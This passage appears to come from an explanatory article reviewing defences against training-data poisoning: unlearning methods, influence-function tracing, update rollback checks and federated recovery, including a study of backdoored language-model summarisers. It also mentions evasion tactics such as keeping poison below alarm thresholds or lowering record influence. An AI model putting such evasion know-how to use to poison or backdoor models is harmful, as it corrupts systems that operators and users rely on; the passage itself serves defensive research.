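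Summarising earlier work, Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that existing methods degrade rapidly once α falls below 80%. This figure matches Goel and colleagues' patch test, but it shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. Finding half the bots removes nearly half the error in the vote on a post, and Potion works against patches when far fewer than 80% of the patched records are known.

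Newatia and colleagues' own method, RELOAD, corrected a CIFAR-10 model when they had identified only 10 of 100 poisoned photos. It requires the operator to save one quantity at the end of training, the gradient over all the data, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the total error. Later, the operator computes the gradient over the records it wants to keep and subtracts it:

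gradient of the removed records = saved gradient − gradient of the kept records

RELOAD takes one step that makes the model fit the removed records less well, resets the parameters most closely tied to them, and then trains the model on the kept records. The result is surprising because the kept records still included 90 poisoned photos, which should have taught the model the poison again, according to Schoepf and colleagues' explanation. On poisoned CIFAR-100 data, a slower method did better than RELOAD.

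An operator may no longer have any of its training data. For this case, *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of new records with the same kind of corruption to estimate a correction to the parameters, much as Rezaei and colleagues subtracted the effect of false information using an old checkpoint. The method nearly eliminated hidden triggers like the white patch and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. An operator could try this with records from its own test bots, if those bots behaved like the ones that had contaminated the model. Nobody seems to have tried this on real traffic.

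### Tracing a wrong output back to its source

All these methods start from some known or suspected bad records, but sometimes an operator has only a symptom, such as a chatbot telling a customer that the Alto is waterproof. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular output.

Take a model with only two parameters, and suppose the false answer becomes more likely if they change in the direction (2, −1). Training on record A changes them by (0.3, −0.1), and training on record B by (−0.1, 0.4). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives

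- record A: 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × (−0.1) = 0.7
- record B: 2 × (−0.1) + (−1) × 0.4 = −0.6

Record A made the model more likely to give the false answer and record B made it less likely, so the operator would investigate A. Real influence functions do this for millions of parameters and also correct for how each parameter's effect depends on the others.

Plain influence scores are often poor at finding poisoned records in large networks. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) improves on them by tracking how the scores change. The method takes one misclassified picture, gives it a random different label, and blurs, rotates or recolours it. It then recalculates every training record's influence, and repeats this with other alterations. The scores of poisoned records drop consistently, because these records supported that wrong answer, while the scores of clean records show no clear trend. The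 method flags records whose scores fall sharply in nearly every repetition.

Li and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with three kinds of planted poison, each in both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In all six cases, fewer than 5% of the attacks on test pictures succeeded after they retrained the model without the flagged photos. The best of the other detection methods did this in three of the six. Li and colleagues' method worked even though most of the photos it flagged were clean. For a faint pattern spread across the whole picture in CIFAR-10, it caught all 500 poisoned photos, but only 13% of the photos it flagged were poisoned, so the researchers also discarded about 3,300 good photos, or 6.5% of the collection, with little loss of accuracy.

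Another result shows that α can be misleading. In an attack called Witches' Brew, the attacker alters photos almost invisibly but keeps their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 the method found only 19% of these photos, yet retraining without that 19% stopped the attack completely. When the other 81% were removed instead, the attack still worked every time. Only a few of the poisoned photos made the attack work, so finding those mattered more than finding most of the poisoned photos.

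When Li and colleagues started the search from a known poisoned training photo instead of a misclassified test picture, the repair failed on CIFAR-10 but succeeded on CIFAR-100. An operator that has both a known bot record and an example of the model's errors should probably start from the error. Starting from several errors is better than starting from one. With patched photos in Imagenette, a collection of larger pictures, using five misclassified pictures instead of one raised the share of flagged photos that were actually poisoned from 49% to 67%.

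Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They planted false summaries in the data used to fine-tune nine text-summarising models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Some summaries reversed the sentiment of the original document, while others were toxic, changed facts or added bias. They then looked for training examples with unusually high influence over a set of clean documents, checked these for suspicious content, and adjusted the models to fit the suspicious examples less well. This restored 85% of the models' original behaviour on average, using a quarter to a sixth of the computation needed for retraining. When attackers adapted to the defence, for instance by writing examples with less influence, it still restored 78% to 82%.

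Tracing is suited to contamination that produces a recognisably wrong answer. If bots slightly raise thousands of popular products in a shop's ranking, the ranking may never look wrong to anyone. Each bot record would also have too little influence to stand out from an ordinary customer's.

### Checking each update before keeping it

An operator can also try to limit how long bad records affect the model. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) analyses a system that learns from successive batches of data, checks each update, and rolls the model back if the check fails.

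A large change in the parameters after an update can be a sign of bad data, but it doesn't show which batch is bad. If the parameters move far on Tuesday, Tuesday's data may be bad, or Monday's may have been bad and Tuesday's good data are pulling the model back. Hu and Duan therefore calculate a score from the last two movements together, in a way that cancels the influence of everything before Monday. A high score means that at least one of the two batches is suspect. Because the score doesn't show which one, the system discards both updates and returns to Sunday's parameters.

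They prove a guarantee for this method under strict assumptions:

- The model is linear, so its output is a weighted sum of its inputs.
- The correct parameters stay the same throughout.
- The attacker changes only the labels or other target values, not the inputs.
- The number of poisoned batches, K, stays fixed however long training continues.
- The batches together contain enough information to learn every parameter.

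If w* is the correct set of parameters and w_T is what the model has learned after T batches, then

E‖w_T − w*‖² = O(K²/(εT))

The left-hand side is the expected squared distance between the learned and the correct parameters. The O means that this distance is at most some constant times the expression in brackets. ε is the accepted risk that the system ever raises an alarm when the last two batches are both good. The bound means that the model's error shrinks towards zero as good batches accumulate, however large the attacks are, because very large attacks set off the alarm and smaller ones do limited damage that later data dilutes.

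An attacker who stays below the threshold can still slow learning and make the model less accurate in the meantime. Doubling the number of poisoned batches quadruples the bound on the error. Reducing the risk of false alarms requires a higher threshold, which lets the attacker do more without crossing it.

The guarantee fails if poisoning continues at a steady rate. With 10 poisoned batches in 1,000, K²/T is 0.1. At the same 1% rate over 10,000 batches, K is 100 and K²/T is 1. Hu and Duan also prove that if an attacker keeps pushing a fixed share of batches in a chosen direction, in some cases no method of this general type can guarantee that the model will learn the correct parameters. Such poisoning can be statistically indistinguishable from a genuine change in the data. Bots that visit a shop every day and favour the same products are closer to this case than to an occasional attack.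 Real customers' tastes also change, which breaks the assumption of fixed correct parameters. A sudden rush for winter coats might set off the alarm and cause the shop to discard two days of good data.

Hu and Duan also tested the method on image classifiers, using CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 divided into 100 batches, 10 of them poisoned. They used a simpler rule, which raises an alarm when the score is far above its recent average, and it caught every attack. On CIFAR-100, where they trained only the last layer of an existing model, the protected model was about as accurate as an unattacked one. The attacks had little visible effect on the unprotected model's accuracy, although the score jumped each time. A test of performance before each release, like Cursor's, might therefore miss poisoning that a check on the parameters would catch. But an attacker who increased the poison slowly might also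 raise the recent average and avoid the alarm.

The full method would be hard to apply to a large model because it stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, or 3 trillion for a model with a million parameters. Approximations can reduce the storage so that it grows only in proportion to p.

### Recovery in federated learning

Removing one participant's influence is easier if the operator has stored each contribution separately. This is possible in *federated learning*, in which many devices train a shared model. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the parameters to a central server, which combines them. Google's Gboard keyboard learns to predict text this way, according to *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

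In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 participants, six of them malicious, training a model to recognise handwritten digits. The server had kept the last ten updates from each malicious participant. It averaged these to estimate the direction they had pushed the model, then used a small set of clean data to adjust the estimate towards the most harmful version of that push. It subtracted the result from the model over ten rounds while the honest participants continued training. Ordinary training then ran for 40 rounds. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 96.3%, compared with 97.8% after full retraining. The repair took 124 seconds, compared with 406 for retraining.

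Zhao and colleagues assumed that the server had already identified all six malicious participants, so α was 100%. A malicious participant that the server had missed would keep sending harmful updates during the repair.

Storing updates by participant also reduces the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, because someone with access to a phone's updates may be able to reconstruct some of the data on it. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore split each update into coded pieces and distribute them among the participants. A certain number of participants must combine their pieces to recover an update, so no participant can read it alone.
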